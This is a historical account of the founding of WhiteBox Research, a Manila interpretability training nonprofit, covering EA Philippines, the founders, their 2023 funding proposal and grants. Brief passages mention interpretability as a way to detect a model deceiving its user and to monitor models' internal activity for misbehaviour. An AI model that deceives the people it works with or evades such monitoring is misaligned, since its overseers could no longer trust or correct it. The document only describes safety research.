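# The founding of WhiteBox Research in Manila and the people who started it

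## What WhiteBox Research was and the Manila community it came from

WhiteBox Research is a nonprofit project that trains people to do AI safety research. Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic started it in Manila in August 2023. All three were active in EA Philippines, the national effective altruism group that Tan had helped found in 2018.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Its members work on global health, farmed animal welfare and risks that could do lasting damage to humanity, and many of them count advanced AI among those risks. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

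WhiteBox chose mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI safety research. A language model writes by predicting the next word. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside the model until it predicts well, so any rules it follows are somewhere in those numbers rather than written down by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those rules. WhiteBox Research reported in 2024 that the winning team of its first trainees at a two-day hackathon that year had looked for the structures inside a model that predict "has" or "have", since a model should favour "has" after "the dog" and "have" after "the dogs". A common way to search for such structures is to alter one internal part at a time and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers hope these methods will eventually answer larger questions, such as whether a model is deceiving the person it is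 talking to. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes the field among the safety research areas of its fellowship for engineers and researchers.

The founders of WhiteBox mainly wanted to train people to do this research. People in the movement call this field-building, which means bringing newcomers into a research field and training them. Arkose, another field-building nonprofit, held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 to draw them into AI safety, and then closed for lack of money. WhiteBox instead taught people early in their careers in person, so it needed interested young people in one city. EA Philippines had spent five years gathering such people in Manila.

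### How EA Philippines began and grew

The group started as a Facebook page. In *How I learned about EA and how EA Philippines started*, Brian Tan recalled searching Facebook around August 2018 for a Philippine effective altruism group and finding none. When he searched again around October, he found a page for "Effective Altruism Manila" with about 40 likes. He messaged the page and learned that Kate Lupango ran it alone. They met, and Lupango invited Nastassja "Tanya" Quijano, who she had heard was also interested.

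The group therefore has two starting dates. Lupango began on her own in September 2018, when she made the page. In November she, Tan and Quijano met and agreed to build a group together, and Tan's annual report for 2020 and the group's later accounts give November as the founding date. On 30 November the founders announced themselves in a short post, *Effective Altruism Philippines*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They had held two meet-ups, with four people at each, and they asked for advice on a speaker. The fourth person was Jeffrey Escobal, who became less involved after the first few events, which is presumably why later reports name only three founders.

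For the next two years the founders ran the group alongside their jobs. By Tan's count, eight people were helping to organise effective altruism in the country at the end of 2019: the three founders and five students at the Ateneo de Manila University, who had started a chapter called EA Blue. A year later there were 43. The pandemic had pushed everything online, and Tan thought the group's best programme so far was a nine-week discussion group held over video calls. Thirty-one people signed up and 15 finished, which required attending four of the eight meetings, a requirement Tan called low.

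The founders applied in June 2020 for a community building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports the movement's local groups. Paid work began when the one-year grant started on 15 October 2020, and CEA then extended the grant to 31 January 2022. Tan's *EA Philippines' achievements during our Community Building Grant* (2022) reports that the grant paid for the equivalent of 1.2 people working full time, on average. Tan did about two thirds of the work. The size of the grant is not public because the founders preferred not to share their salaries outside the movement.

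Most of the growth in those months came from universities. Two more chapters started in late 2020, at the University of the Philippines Diliman and De La Salle University, giving the group a presence at each of the country's top three universities. The De La Salle students soon gave up official recognition to avoid the paperwork and renamed their chapter EA Taft, after the avenue outside. The chapters relied mainly on an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course of eight to ten weeks. They ran five of these during the grant, and 126 people graduated.

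Tan estimated that EA Philippines had 168 active members by the end of January 2022, about 3.6 times as many as in October 2020. The group held no in-person events during that period. An active member was anyone who had spent ten hours in the past year on activities of the group or its chapters, so a student who attended most of one fellowship would qualify. The 168 members included 125 university students and 26 professionals.

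CEA was by then narrowing its grant programme, and the group turned to the EA Infrastructure Fund. The Fund had already given $11,000 in 2021 for a side project researching which mental health charities would be worth starting in Southeast Asia. In February 2022, according to EA Philippines, it gave $89,350 for a year of community building at 2.32 FTE. That paid for a full-time executive director, Elmerei Cuevas, and four part-time staff, including Tan. In March 2023 it gave another $45,311 for six months at 2.50 FTE. The monthly rate was about the same, but the group now had funding only until September. The salary table in EA Philippines (2023), the group's report on the second grant, adds up to $89,350 and covers the 2022 grant, not the $45,311.

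| Period | Funder | Amount | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to January 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism | not public | 1.20 FTE on average |
| February 2022 to January 2023 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $89,350 | 2.32 FTE |
| Six months from March 2023 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $45,311 | 2.50 FTE |

### An earlier spin-off, and a looser tie

Before WhiteBox, three people from EA Philippines set up Animal Empathy Philippines in late 2021 to build a community of advocates for farmed animals. They were Lupango; Marifel "Ging" Geronimo, a volunteer who had joined through the 2020 discussion group; and Janaisa Baril, who handled EA Philippines' communications and events. The EA Animal Welfare Fund gave them $64,000 to cover the equivalent of 1.53 full-time staff for a year.

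Geronimo, in *Introducing Animal Empathy Philippines*, traced the idea to a course on animal advocacy that EA Philippines ran from July to September 2021. (She counted 14 people who completed it; Tan counted 17 out of 23.) The founders then talked to three organisations already working on farmed animals in the country, and learned that the organisations' biggest obstacle was a shortage of good job candidates. So they decided to supply people to the field, much as WhiteBox would later do in AI safety.

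Geronimo's organisation was formally tied to EA Philippines. She called it a "spin-off" and an "incubatee" of the group, and Tan listed it first among the projects the group had incubated. It grew out of one of the group's programmes, and its founders launched it at the group's year-end event.

WhiteBox's founders did not describe their project in those terms. *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, the funding proposal they posted in 2023, shows that they were connected to EA Philippines as individuals. Tan had co-founded the national group, Tahimic helped to run EA Taft, and Urzo was a member Tan knew to be interested in AI safety. Their referees included Cuevas, the national group's executive director, and Quijano. Their 2024 proposal gave the "active EA community" as one reason for working in Manila, alongside the cost of living, the use of English and easy visas.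 EA Philippines (2025) wrote that its members lead organisations in AI safety, animal welfare and health, which is a weaker claim than having incubated them. Animal Empathy Philippines, like WhiteBox, had its own grant from an outside fund, but EA Philippines helped to create it as an organisation. For WhiteBox, the evidence is of members who started something and expected the group to help.

EA Philippines also had less to build on in AI, which had never been its main subject. Tan explained in 2022 that the group gave more weight than groups abroad to farmed animals, health and development, and mental health, because it wanted to favour the problems that Filipinos were better placed to work on. In October 2020, as the EA Forum's *Philippines* page records, Tan asked for comments on career advice for Filipinos interested in technical AI safety. Two student interns then wrote two reports under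 the group's supervision, a guide to getting a computer science PhD abroad and a set of views on AI safety from five Filipinos in computer science. They finished both in August 2021, but the group published neither. Tan later thought that supervising the work might not have been a good use of his time.

### What the community could offer in 2023

Interest in AI had grown by the time the three founders wrote their proposal. Tan estimated that at least 12 people in EA Philippines had a strong interest in AI safety or AI risk. In April 2023 the group counted two professionals working on AI safety projects and at least ten students who regularly discussed the subject in depth. The similar totals are only weak confirmation, because Tan was close to the group and both counts may well be based on the same acquaintances. A reading group on AI safety drew 13 people that year, and ten completed it.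 In July 2023 Tahimic and two other members gave an introductory talk on AI risk and governance at the group's monthly meet-up. Tahimic wrote in the proposal that his talks, reading groups and conversations had led more than ten people to seek volunteer work in AI safety field-building.

Tan's list of twelve people included Urzo and Tahimic themselves, so even if everyone else on it had joined, they would barely have made up the 10 to 15 participants the founders hoped for. EA Philippines was a larger pool to recruit from. By September 2023 it counted 297 graduates of introductory fellowships, 80 of whom had gone on to a more advanced or specialised programme. Most of the graduates were students who had already shown they would do weeks of reading on an unusual subject.

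The founders planned to get modest practical help from the community. They wrote in their proposal that they would "likely tap the help of someone in EA Philippines" or a student chapter for operations such as event logistics. In its April assessment, EA Philippines had listed a local subgroup for AI safety and policy among the gaps it might fill, and thought it could at least look for people to lead one over the next year or two. WhiteBox appeared four months later. People like Tahimic and Urzo were the most likely to lead such a subgroup, but nothing else in the record connects it to WhiteBox.

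### The loss of funding and the partial recovery

EA Philippines lost its staff three months after WhiteBox began in August 2023. In April, it had listed the end of its funding after September as a threat. In August, the Infrastructure Fund said it was short of money and could no longer support projects it would have supported in the past. It did not renew the group's grant, but gave $15,100 to cover two months of winding down. EA Philippines announced that the last day for Cuevas and two colleagues was 30 November. A new board of Quijano, Tan and Raymund Bermejo took over the search for leaders and money, so for a while Tan was helping to rescue EA Philippines while launching WhiteBox.

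The effort to rescue EA Philippines went slowly. By the group's own later account, its new executive director, Mark Romero, resigned in January 2024, about a month after the new team started. The board asked his two associates, Sam Ackary and Zian Bonoan, to lead the group together, each working half time. The change in leadership caused a delay of about three months, and fundraising took four or five. WhiteBox opened its first fellowship in February 2024, when the community around it had hardly any paid organisers.

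Between April 2024 and March 2025, the group raised about $53,525. Donors in the Meta Charity Funding Circle gave about $43,772, CEA gave about $7,054, and individual donors gave the rest. The group spent roughly half and carried the remainder forward. It recruited 34 people for an introductory fellowship, against a goal of 30, and held ten community events with an average attendance of 13. It also supported a new chapter in Davao, in the south of the country, and planned a one-day summit in Makati, part of Metro Manila, for September 2025.

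Ackary and Bonoan acknowledged that they had concentrated on a few committed members and that growth had levelled off. It had become harder to interest new people since the pandemic and the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The group was still not a registered organisation in the Philippines, which made it harder to receive money. To make this easier, they considered partnering with Players Philanthropy Fund, the Texas charity through which WhiteBox Research takes donations. They had hired a part-time associate in November 2024 and wanted to build up to a team of 2 to 2.5 full-time equivalents, about the size of the team the Infrastructure Fund had paid for until 2023.

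## Who founded it and what they had done before

Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded WhiteBox. Tan had worked professionally in effective altruism. Tahimic was a computer science student who had taken his first course on effective altruism in 2022. Urzo had co-founded a virtual reality company and was trying to become an AI safety researcher. In August 2023 they asked for funding to cover 1.9 full-time equivalents between them, so each would work part time.

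Most details of their careers come from short biographies they wrote for that funding proposal. They had a reason to present themselves well, so it matters how many of these details other people confirm.

### Clark Urzo

Urzo wrote in the proposal that in 2015 he co-founded Veer, which he called one of the first virtual reality companies in the Philippines. It ran promotions for large local companies in more than 20 cities. Its main product was a virtual training course for airline cabin crew, which he said the national civil aviation authority had certified. He was also a key organiser of VR Philippines, a group for virtual reality developers, where he managed hackathons with several dozen teams.

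Press coverage and a conference biography confirm the company and its product, but they don't mention Urzo. BusinessWorld, a Manila newspaper, interviewed Veer's 22-year-old chief executive, Charles Justin Lim, who wanted to train cabin crew by simulating a plane fire in virtual reality. When In Manila, a local website, reported that Veer won a start-up contest with the same idea. Vergara wrote in *The rising tech start-up scene in the Philippines* that Lim established the company in 2016 and that Philippine Airlines was a client. *Cristopher David*, a speaker biography from the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, credits David with co-founding Veer and founding VR Philippines.

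The accounts may still be consistent. BusinessWorld also reported that Lim first co-founded a company called Reality+, which then merged with another technology group to form Veer. If Urzo belonged to the other group, that would explain both his earlier date and his absence from profiles of Lim, but this is a guess.

Better support comes from Pioneer, a company that ran online tournaments to find talented people and fund their projects. In 2018 it announced that Urzo, then 23, was one of 17 winners of its first tournament, and that he had co-founded a virtual reality company by the age of 19. He would therefore have co-founded it by 2015, as he said. Pioneer probably got the information from Urzo himself, but published it five years before he needed it for WhiteBox.

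His winning project was a programming language that would let anyone who could code contribute to physics research, for example by simulating bodies that move under gravity. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his entry in *Meet the Pioneers* (2018) as one of two examples of the winners. According to Pioneer's later profile, *Clark Urzo*, he then dropped the language for Blackbelt, a project in which new writers and coders learned in pairs. The founders told a commenter on their proposal that he had also taught classes of more than 40 people.

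Urzo turned to AI safety later. He worked briefly on video compression as a machine learning engineer for Active Theory, a California start-up. In 2022 he received a small grant to move into technical alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Olivia Jimenez and Akash Wasil arranged the grant through FTX's regranting programme, in which people chosen by the funder awarded grants at their own discretion.

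He then attended the virtual workshops of the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under established ones. He was in researcher John Wentworth's group, although Joe Collman did most of the teaching. Attending the workshops was a modest credential. The founders wanted their own trainees to go further and be able to do serious research, for example as MATS research fellows. In early 2023 Urzo was also a discussion leader for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

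In a comment on Manifund, the website where the founders posted their proposal, Urzo argued that even alignment papers have to start from existing knowledge. For mechanistic interpretability, he listed as prerequisites parts of linear algebra, the programming language Python and some skill at avoiding human terms when explaining a network's behaviour. He expected such prerequisites to deepen as the field matured, which is an argument for structured training.

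Urzo was connected to effective altruism more through AI and the rationalist community, an overlapping group interested in reasoning well, than through organising in Manila. He estimated that he had spent over 2,000 hours reading rationalist writers. In 2018 he briefly helped run a writing group on a Reddit forum for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. EA Philippines profiled nine of its members in its report on 2022, including Tahimic but not Urzo.

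He was to lead WhiteBox's training at 0.8 FTE, the largest time commitment of the three. He also expected to spend September 2023 at a residency in Prague while the project was getting started.

### Brian Tan

Tan learned about effective altruism in 2017 from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. By 2020 he was a senior product designer at First Circle, a company that lends to businesses in the Philippines. That August CEA offered him and his co-founders at EA Philippines their first grant, which would pay for about three days a week of his time.

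Tan tried to keep both jobs, working 24 hours a week at each, but gave up after six weeks and left First Circle in December 2020. In January 2021, when he was 23, he wrote that he had been at risk of burning out and had realised he was staying at First Circle mainly for the money. He had written the first draft of the grant application, and at one point put its chance of success at 10%, partly because no other group in Asia had such a grant.

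CEA began paying Tan for full-time work in March 2021. He cut his hours at EA Philippines to between seven and ten a week that July and August, according to his report on the grant, to attend a programme run by Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities. He also did small jobs elsewhere in the movement, such as redesigning the website of EA Funds and answering newcomers' questions online for CEA. In December 2021 he became a half-time contractor at CEA, supporting effective altruism groups around the world. By July 2022 he was working there full time, and he later spent about half a day a week advising EA Philippines.

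Project Offbeat's *Brian Tan's Path*, the description of a Philippine podcast episode featuring Tan, lists the same roles at CEA, EA Philippines and WhiteBox. Podcast hosts normally get such facts from the guest, so the description adds little evidence. The grant reports and the reference Tan offered from his manager at CEA are better evidence.

Tan had turned to AI safety only recently. In early 2022, he planned to keep building the movement for another two to five years or longer. By August 2023, he wanted to leave his role at CEA to work on AI safety, and he named WhiteBox as one way to do it. He said he had read most of a series by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of the material in the first three weeks of a course on alignment. He was also starting on the prerequisites in a guide by Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher whose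 list of 200 open problems the founders wanted their trainees to attempt.

Because of his experience, he would handle marketing, operations and project management at WhiteBox, working at 0.7 FTE, while the other two would do the technical teaching.

### Kriz Tahimic

Tahimic was the third founder. He had left by mid-2024, when WhiteBox Research listed only Urzo and Tan as co-founders. In an update that spring, Tan thanked him for his help in "co-founding and launching WhiteBox with us".

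When WhiteBox began, Tahimic was in the fourth year of a computer science degree at De La Salle University, on a full scholarship. He had joined the effective altruism movement through EA Blue, the Ateneo chapter, where he took the introductory fellowship in 2022, and then took the technical track of AGI Safety Fundamentals. In July 2022 he and Neil Limbaga, an Ateneo student, started weekly calls for members of EA Philippines who wanted to study a machine learning safety course from the Center for AI Safety. EA Philippines described this in a February 2023 report. Tan co-wrote the report, but it came out six months before WhiteBox began, so EA Philippines had no reason to promote Tahimic as a founder.

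Tahimic's role at EA Taft, the chapter at his own university, was newer. The chapter was inactive at the end of 2022, when EA Philippines thought it better to help members such as Tahimic learn about particular causes than to have them organise. EA Philippines restarted the chapter in 2023. It reported that September that Tahimic and Shan Adorna represented EA Taft in a CEA programme that gives student organisers a mentor.

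Tahimic's unfinished thesis was the only interpretability research that the founders described as their own. It was about superposition, in which a neural network stores more features of its input than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a layer with three neurons. Three features can each have their own neuron, but any further feature has to overlap with the others, which does little harm if the features are rarely active.

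As a student, Tahimic wanted to reduce superposition using L1 regularisation and adversarial training. L1 regularisation adds a penalty during training that pushes many of a network's values towards zero. Adversarial training gives the network inputs altered to fool it. He took the idea from work at Anthropic on superposition in very small networks, and researchers kept working on the question. Bereska, who studies interpretability and robustness, later reported in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the effect of adversarial training on a network's features depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. Adversarial training alone would probably not have worked the same way in every case.

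He was still learning the basics while working on the thesis. He had finished the prerequisites in Nanda's guide and was following a beginners' tutorial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He was to work 40% of full-time hours and share the curriculum design, teaching and mentoring with Urzo.

### Kyle Reynoso

Kyle Reynoso joined as a part-time teaching assistant in February 2024, six months after the project began, and was not a founder. Tan introduced him as a former officer of a student effective altruism chapter who had graduated in computer science with the highest honours from the country's top university. His day job was as a machine learning engineer at an Australian start-up that uses AI to check whether marketing follows the rules.

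*Intro to AI Safety Talk*, an event page from a newer student group called AI Safety Diliman, also lists his university as the University of the Philippines Diliman and his degree year as 2023. Only Tan reports the honours and the chapter role. Reynoso's job filled a gap in experience, since neither Tan nor Tahimic had listed any work as a machine learning engineer and Urzo's had been brief.

### Advisers and referees

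The founders looked for technical experience outside the team. Before they posted the 2023 proposal, Callum McDougall had agreed to advise them. He had co-founded ARENA, an AI safety training programme similar to the course they were planning. For the research stage, they expected Urzo and Tahimic to advise the trainees while an outside researcher advised the two of them.

By mid-2024 they also listed Lee Sharkey as an adviser. Sharkey worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He was the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with Bilal Chughtai and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, including Nanda. The founders did not state in either proposal how much time McDougall or Sharkey gave them, so the listings are better evidence of access to experts than of regular supervision.

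Each founder also named three referees in 2023.

| Founder | Planned time | Referees |
|---|---|---|
| Clark Urzo | 0.8 FTE | Chris Leong, founder of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand; Joe Collman, technical lead at SERI MATS; Elmerei Cuevas, executive director of EA Philippines |
| Brian Tan | 0.7 FTE | Amarins Veringa, his manager at CEA; Dewi Erwan, co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses; Nastassja Quijano, co-founder of EA Philippines |
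| Kriz Tahimic | 0.4 FTE | Elmerei Cuevas; Conor Spence, his coach at Effective Thesis, which advises students; Wrenata Sproat of the Global Challenges Project, which ran a workshop he had attended |

Cuevas was a referee for two of the founders, so there were eight referees in all. Every one worked in effective altruism or AI safety. Several had taught, coached or managed the founder who named them, so they could say whether he was reliable and learned quickly. None came from Veer, First Circle or Active Theory, and the founders did not describe any of them as an interpretability researcher.

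Tan was the best known of the three. Gaurav Yadav, a community builder who commented on the proposal, had seen his work in the movement's online channels and thought the founders would carry out their plans if they got funding. Renan Araujo, who gave the project its first grant, wrote that he appreciated Tan's work at CEA and EA Philippines and knew less about the other two.

### How well their experience fitted the plan

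The founders were a strong team for running a course. Tan had recruited students and volunteers for years, and had won grants and accounted for how he spent them. Urzo had helped start a company and run large hackathons. All three had led discussions, taught or given talks, and they knew the organisations their best trainees might apply to next.

They had much less experience in interpretability research. In the proposal, none of them cited a published paper or article on the subject. They promised that Urzo and Tahimic would post projects online and try to place in an interpretability hackathon before their trainees entered one. They also set aside about 20% of their paid time for their own learning, or roughly two working days a week shared among three people. Urzo and Tahimic expected to study in unpaid hours too.

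This mattered less for the first part of the programme, in which trainees would learn the basics, because good materials already existed and a teacher who has recently learned something can often explain it well. The later research would need someone to judge whether a question was worth a beginner's time, notice when an experiment had gone wrong and decide whether a result was new. The founders had little practice at any of this, and Tan mentioned no interpretability research when he introduced Reynoso. They depended on people outside the team for that part of the plan.

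## The 2023 proposal, the doubts raised and the first grants

In the summer of 2023, the founders posted a funding proposal on Manifund, where anyone could read it and comment, including people with money to grant. The proposal is the earliest known public account of WhiteBox. In the comments, two outsiders raised doubts about the project before it had trained anyone.

WhiteBox Research sought $73,460 to pay its three founders part time for nine months and to cover running costs. The founders planned to spend about 70% of their time finding and training people, 20% on their own learning, and the remaining 10% on a longer-term goal of building a community of alignment researchers in Southeast Asia that could complement those in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

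### What the founders planned to achieve

The programme would start with eight weeks of training for 10 to 15 people, in or near one of Metro Manila's top universities. The founders chose a "flipped classroom", in which trainees study the material beforehand and spend the meetings on exercises. They also wanted to use mastery learning, in which trainees move on only once they understand the current unit well.

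The trainees would then enter an interpretability hackathon. A series called Alignment Jam held one roughly every three months, and the founders wanted their group to finish in the top three. If the series fell behind schedule, they would look for an equally credible competition, "possibly organized by us", though a prize in their own competition would have been much weaker evidence.

After that, the best trainees would write for a shared public blog modelled on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. The founders hoped for three to five good posts that researchers in the field would endorse. The posts could report new findings or explain existing ones.

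The final stage was a series of research sprints on Neel Nanda's concrete open problems. The founders wanted to publish a full solution to at least one problem, then more in the months after the programme. They admitted that the problems were not necessarily the most important in interpretability, but picked them because few people had tried them, so a solution would be new and other researchers could build on it. That makes sense for an exercise, although researchers may have left some alone because they didn't expect to learn much from the answers.

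The founders wanted at least three trainees, or between a fifth and a third of the group, to be able to do serious interpretability research by the end of the nine months. A trainee could show this by becoming a research fellow at MATS or by reaching "a certain bar of research quality". The founders did not define the bar or name anyone who would judge it. The goals of a MATS place or a hackathon result were more useful to a funder because an outsider could check them.

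### Why one subject, and why Manila

Most courses for newcomers covered AI safety broadly. The founders cited BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals and EffiSciences' ML4Good as examples. They thought hardly anyone had tried having a whole group work on one narrow area until it had deep expertise. The only case they knew of in interpretability was REMIX, run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

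They chose interpretability partly because of its "tight feedback loops". A beginner who changes part of a small model sees the effect almost immediately, while someone working on how to supervise AI systems much more capable than people has no test that quick.

The founders also thought a narrow programme might produce better researchers for less money than larger ones, but they gave no costs for the larger programmes. Their budget of $73,460 came to between $4,900 and $7,300 per trainee, or about $24,500 for each of the three researchers they hoped to produce. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work on AI and other long-term risks, had given one person $70,000 that spring to spend six months learning interpretability from Nanda's curriculum. That grant was nearly three times what WhiteBox budgeted per researcher, but it was a salary for the learner, whereas WhiteBox's budget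 paid the teachers.

A narrow course is also more likely to become outdated if its subject changes, as interpretability has. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Nanda, WhiteBox adviser Callum McDougall and others, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems more directly related to safety. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to understand models fully to work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour. Both teams still study what happens inside models, so much of what a WhiteBox trainee learned should remain useful.

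The case for Manila was that a furnished one-bedroom flat there cost $250 to $400 a month, most people a visiting researcher would deal with spoke English, and the visa rules were lax. A researcher could therefore work there for much longer on the same grant, and people who could not afford London or Berkeley would have somewhere to go.

This argument applies mainly to the later research community. The first trainees would already live in or near Manila, so cheap flats and easy visas mattered little to them. The pilot did benefit from cheaper staff. Its full budget was about $4,300 a month per full-time equivalent (FTE), including running costs. The founders also set a minimum budget of $34,700 for six months at 1.8 FTE, or about $3,200 a month per FTE, nearly the same as EA Philippines had received for salaries in 2022.

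In 2024 WhiteBox Research made an argument that suits a training programme better. It said that Southeast Asia has about 700 million people and hardly any other programmes that teach AI safety. If so, even a modest course could reach people whom nobody else was teaching.

### Yadav's questions

Gaurav Yadav, the community builder who expected the founders to carry out their plans if they got funding, could not commit any money himself. He raised several doubts but warned that he had written them very quickly. Urzo wrote most of the founders' reply.

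Yadav saw some benefit in another hub but wondered whether people interested in alignment would gain more from visiting Berkeley, where many of the field's researchers work. Urzo agreed that a visit was worthwhile for anyone with the means. But he argued that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip expensive or difficult, especially with funding so tight, and could get to Manila more easily.

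Yadav also questioned the research sprints because he suspected, with 45% confidence, that people learn less when they rush. Urzo replied that he wanted trainees to explore quickly, because "moving around produces information." He did not want them to hurry out papers or grind through the problems like coding puzzles. A trainee might split an open question into two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in one sitting, and find the mistakes and dead ends early.

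That is a reasonable way to teach research, since beginners often spend weeks on an idea that a short test would have ruled out. But it works only if somebody can tell a dead end from a badly run experiment, which beginners often can't do.

Yadav was 60% sure that interpretability was already slightly saturated. Urzo did not answer this point. The founders had claimed only that few people were working on the problems in Nanda's list, which could be true even if the field as a whole was crowded. There is some evidence for Yadav's view. The LTFF alone made at least ten grants between April and September 2023 for people to study interpretability, do research in it or build tools for it. But the field still had many open problems, which Sharkey and colleagues reviewed in 2025. A field can have plenty of unsolved problems and still have too few experienced people to supervise everyone who wants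 to work on them.

Finally, Yadav raised a concern about supervision. As far as he could tell, only one of the founders had any formal mentorship or experience in interpretability, and that person could not easily supervise 10 to 15 trainees. He thought the group might need more experienced mentors to catch problems early.

Urzo largely accepted this for the research stage. He was confident about the training stage, because the founders would have to prepare or collect the materials only once and could then concentrate on helping with exercises. For the research stage, he said that he and Tahimic planned to have an outside adviser. They had emailed Nanda and another interpretability researcher, Joseph Bloom, to ask for advice. They hoped to eventually learn enough, or hire enough people, to do all the advising themselves.

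A weakness of this arrangement was that an adviser who heard about the trainees' work from Urzo and Tahimic could help only with the problems those two noticed and passed on. Yadav still thought the answers seemed good and had no further questions.

### Why Araujo gave $12,000

Renan Araujo had recently become a regrantor on Manifund. He had spent the previous year and a half looking for talented young people in Brazil through a programme called Condor Camp. He had talked to Tan some months earlier, and he spoke to all three founders on the day he announced his decision. He said the exchange with Yadav had been useful to him.

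Araujo shared the worry about mentors and expected it to be the main challenge. The founders had never run a similar programme, and Nanda had not yet replied to them. Araujo asked to hear from someone with experience in this kind of training, but nobody responded to the request in the comments.

Araujo also worried that people so junior might not be able to run an organisation or follow through on their plans. But he decided that each founder had enough experience in his own field, and he had found Tan organised and competent. He also saw an advantage in their inexperience, because nobody else seemed to be doing this work in the region and running the programme could give the founders the experience to guide others later. He therefore counted what the founders would learn as part of the grant's value, even if their first trainees did only moderately well.

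Another risk was that the founders would not find enough talented people in Manila, in which case the money might do more good near an existing hub. They had listed recruiting fewer than ten reasonably talented people, or having no more than five finish, among the ways they could fail. They planned to put a lot of effort into outreach and to select for motivation first and ability second. They would look for people who had already passed a hard selection process, such as International Mathematical Olympiad contestants and students at the country's best science schools.

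Araujo pointed out that the same objection applies to any project outside the main hubs. He thought the movement had tried too few such projects to know how well they work, so the pilot would be informative whatever its outcome. He added that visa rules keep many talented people away from the hubs. The founders had made a different point about visas, that foreigners could easily enter the Philippines.

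The remaining doubt was about what trainees would do with their skills. Many people in AI safety worry about research that increases the capabilities of AI systems before anyone knows how to make those systems safe. Someone who understands how a model works may find ways to improve it. Araujo called interpretability "quite dual-use" and feared that the first programme of its kind in the region might excite people about capabilities instead of safety.

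The founders answered this in two ways in their proposal. They would not support anyone who wanted to do capabilities research or take a job unrelated to safety at a top AI lab, and they would remove trainees who repeatedly broke a policy on sensitive findings. They also trusted that anyone suited to alignment research would eventually be persuaded by the arguments for safety, provided that discussion stayed open. But the rules would have done little to restrain trainees who had already graduated, and the founders could only hope that the right sort of person would apply. Araujo had a better reason not to worry: AI was already so prominent that a small course in Manila would probably not much change how many people worked on capabilities.

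Araujo liked the project's focus on interpretability, which he thought had a record of getting people interested in AI safety and teaching them skills they could use elsewhere in the field. He also thought the founders had chosen sensible measures of success, and he liked their plan to send their best trainees on to established programmes. That summer, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, he matched a $5,000 donation to a series of international AI safety hackathons, again largely because he thought they helped to find talent. He suggested that someone with a more technical background assess what the hackathons produced. His judgment of WhiteBox is likewise better evidence about the team and the region than about whether the founders could teach interpretability research.

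He gave $12,000 and said he would be excited to see others add at least $23,000. Together the two sums would have just passed the founders' minimum of $34,700.

### How the money added up

The transactions listed for Tan show only four more donations, of between $70 and $150, which brought the total on Manifund to $12,420, just over a third of the minimum. Urzo had set up a prediction market where people could bet on whether the project would reach about $37,000. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, said he especially appreciated the market.

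The founders had said they would also apply to Meta Charity Funders and the LTFF, probably by the end of August. They reported no money from Meta Charity Funders for the first programme. The LTFF approved $61,460, which is the $73,460 the founders had sought minus Araujo's $12,000, so they probably asked for the rest of their budget and received it all. The small donations then took them slightly over their target.

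| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Full budget sought, nine months at 1.9 FTE | $73,460 |
| Minimum, six months at 1.8 FTE | $34,700 |
| Araujo's regrant | $12,000 |
| Four other donations on Manifund | $420 |
| LTFF grant | $61,460 |
| Sum of the grants and donations | $73,880 |
| Total the founders gave in 2024 | $72,490 |

The founders' 2024 total is $1,390 lower than the sum of the grants and donations, and they did not explain the difference. The Manifund amount is probably right, because the five contributions, the three withdrawals and Tan's account of the spending each come to $12,420. The founders may have received slightly less from the LTFF than it approved, or they may have made a mistake in the later total.

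The date of the LTFF grant is also uncertain. Tan wrote in March 2024 that the fund approved it in November 2023, but the grant database lists July. November is more plausible because the founders were still planning to apply when they wrote their proposal and said they had received no funding. The July date may refer to something other than the decision.

WhiteBox applied when LTFF grants were hard to get. The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future, according to *April 2023*, an earlier report on its grants (Bergal, 2023). Applications had risen from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%, in the eleven months from May 2023. Its grants averaged about $38,000, so WhiteBox received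 considerably more than most applicants could expect. The approval is a second favourable judgment of the plan, from a selective fund, although the LTFF's assessors could have read Araujo's reasons before deciding.

The founders started drawing salaries months after the August founding. By Tan's account, the Manifund money paid him, Urzo and Tahimic from around 1 December 2023 to early January 2024, and then Kyle Reynoso for February. Of that money, $8,836.55 went to salaries and the remaining $3,583.45 to operations until late March, including a welcoming retreat, room hire and food.

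No known grant covered the founders' work between August and the end of November. Tan was still employed at CEA and Urzo was due in Prague for September, so they may have done fairly little work in those months or worked unpaid. The nine months they had budgeted for seem to have begun in December, since Tan expected the combined funding to last until around August 2024.

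## The first fellowship and the changes in the team

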